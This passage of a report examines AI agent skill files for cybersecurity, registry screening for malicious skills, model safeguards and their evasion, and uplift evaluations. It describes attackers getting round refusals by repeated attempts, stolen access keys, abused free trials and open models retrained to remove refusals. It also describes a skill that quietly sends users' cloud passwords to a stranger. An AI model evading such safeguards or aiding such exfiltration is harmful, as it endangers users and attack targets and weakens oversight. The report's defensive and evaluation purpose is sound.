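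Some direct evidence suggests that defenders benefit. Trail of Bits, a security firm whose skill library inspired Outflank, lists a flaw in code for checking digital signatures that someone found with one of its skills. One flaw is a modest result, but each such discovery gives the software's maintainers a chance to fix the flaw.

Defenders also have advantages when they use a playbook. They can test their own systems openly and repeatedly, and a company has the source code of its own programs, which an attacker may not have. These advantages help little if nobody fixes the flaws the tests find. Sperisen and colleagues expect unskilled novices to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already.

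SpecterOps (2026) argues that giving defenders wider access to advanced AI also requires authorisation, safeguards and accountable use, but its own library has no comparable controls. This is consistent if most of the dangerous ability comes from the model and only a little from the library's files, which is roughly what RAND's results suggest for ordinary targets.

The library is one of many, so removing any one of them would leave attackers with alternatives. *AIエージェント向け サイバーセキュリティSkills 818件をGitHub公開 MITRE・NISTなど6枠組みに対応* (三村, 2026) describes an independent collection of 818 security skills. The collection has "Anthropic" in its name, but Anthropic did not make it.

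### What registries screen for

A written playbook is hard to control once it is public, because even a long one is small enough to send in a message and anyone can reword it. A determined group can also make its own, as EvoHunt did from public records of known flaws. Authors have the most control before publication, when they can leave out sensitive parts or share them only with people they know.

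Registries, the websites where people find and install skills, could in principle limit which skills spread. They already screen for malicious files, but mainly to protect the people who install them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions, settings and code each look fairly harmless, but together they send the user's passwords for cloud services to a stranger.

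MALSKILLS detects such files by tracing how data moves between the parts of a skill. Its developers ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries and marketplaces. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious, about 0.3% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked all the skills it passed.

*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ClawHub, a large public registry whose automated checks labelled more than 30% of 26,502 skills "suspicious" or "malicious". Many of the labelled skills came from companies with no apparent ill intent, and these skills run code or connect to outside services. The label therefore often indicates a risky ability rather than an attack, which explains at least part of the gap between the two studies.

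Hu and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict these labels from what an author submits. The best program was right 72.6% of the time on a set where guessing would be right half the time. A registry that blocked files based on these predictions would reject many harmless ones.

Removing a malicious skill doesn't always stop its spread either. The security company Snyk found that after ClawHub removed one, a variant was active under a slightly different name and had nearly 100 installations.

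A playbook that helps its user attack someone else may hide nothing, take nothing from the user and work exactly as described. A scanner that checks for theft of the user's data would correctly find none. A stricter scanner might recognise attack techniques, but a penetration tester's skill contains them too. The two uses differ in whether the target's owner has given permission, and the file contains no reliable evidence of that.

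A registry could restrict its most dangerous skills to people who prove that they do security work. This would stop some casual misuse, but it would also delay students and independent researchers. It would do little to stop someone who can get the same file from a code-hosting site or a private chat group.

### Safeguards and access to strong models

A company that runs a model can see what a file leads an agent to do, but a registry cannot. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh also found that safeguards on the major chatbots were significantly reducing harm.

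The Mexican breach shows that an attacker can get around refusals, but an AI company can also look for patterns across many sessions, ban accounts and warn other companies. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier, a program that recognises a particular type of activity. Standing instruction files might make detection easier, because the same text reappears in every session. Anthropic found propaganda operations that had reused files of political doctrine almost word for word in hundreds of sessions.

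Zhuo and colleagues object that none of these safeguards works on an open model run by attackers, who can retrain it to remove its refusals while no company monitors its use. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. These are strong objections to relying on safeguards alone, but companies still have good reason to protect the strongest models they still control. An attacker who has to use a weaker model loses some ability, and a file of expert knowledge may restore only part of it.

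Keeping attackers away from those models is difficult. Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen access keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. Criminals also sell stolen access through unofficial resellers. Google reports that attackers use automated sign-ups and free trials to get anonymous access to premium models.

The restrictions have held in some cases. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, though this finding covers only the activity it could detect.

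Companies are also trying to give defenders access that they withhold from the public. SpecterOps (2026) announced an arrangement in November that lets customers use OpenAI's specialised security models through approved partners for authorised testing. This arrangement allows a person to check who owns the target, which no file scanner can do. The check depends on the partner's security, because a stolen partner account would give an attacker the same access.

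### Testing models with the best available files

A risk evaluation estimates what harm a model could enable, often before release. If evaluators test the model without knowledge files and attackers use it with good ones, the estimate will be too low. The difference can be large, as it was for GPT-5.4 with and without its EvoHunt playbook.

Testing an older and a newer model, each with and without a file, would measure both gains in the illustrative table. Adding novices as users would show whether they can use the help. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks for uplift and want governments to make developers report how much uplift their models may provide. Neither RAND study tested skill files, so a standard benchmark would need to add them.

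A playbook that helps one model can hurt another, so evaluators would need more than one public playbook. They could develop one for each model on practice tasks and then test it on separate tasks. EvoHunt's low development cost suggests that a large developer could afford this.

The targets also need to be harder. SpecterOps helped build a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models, according to its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may soon solve every such exercise in which nobody defends the network. They recommend including active defenders, but this makes an evaluation more expensive, and its result then depends on the defenders' skill.

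A test result can also go out of date after release, because someone may write a better file for the same model. A company that runs its own model can retest it and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has more reason to test with strong files before release and to allow for better ones later.

Playbooks written for testing would be dangerous if they worked well. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining agents built for attack to audited test networks and using what those agents learn to train agents that only defend. The same confinement would suit the playbooks, and evaluators could publish the measured uplift without the text that produced it.
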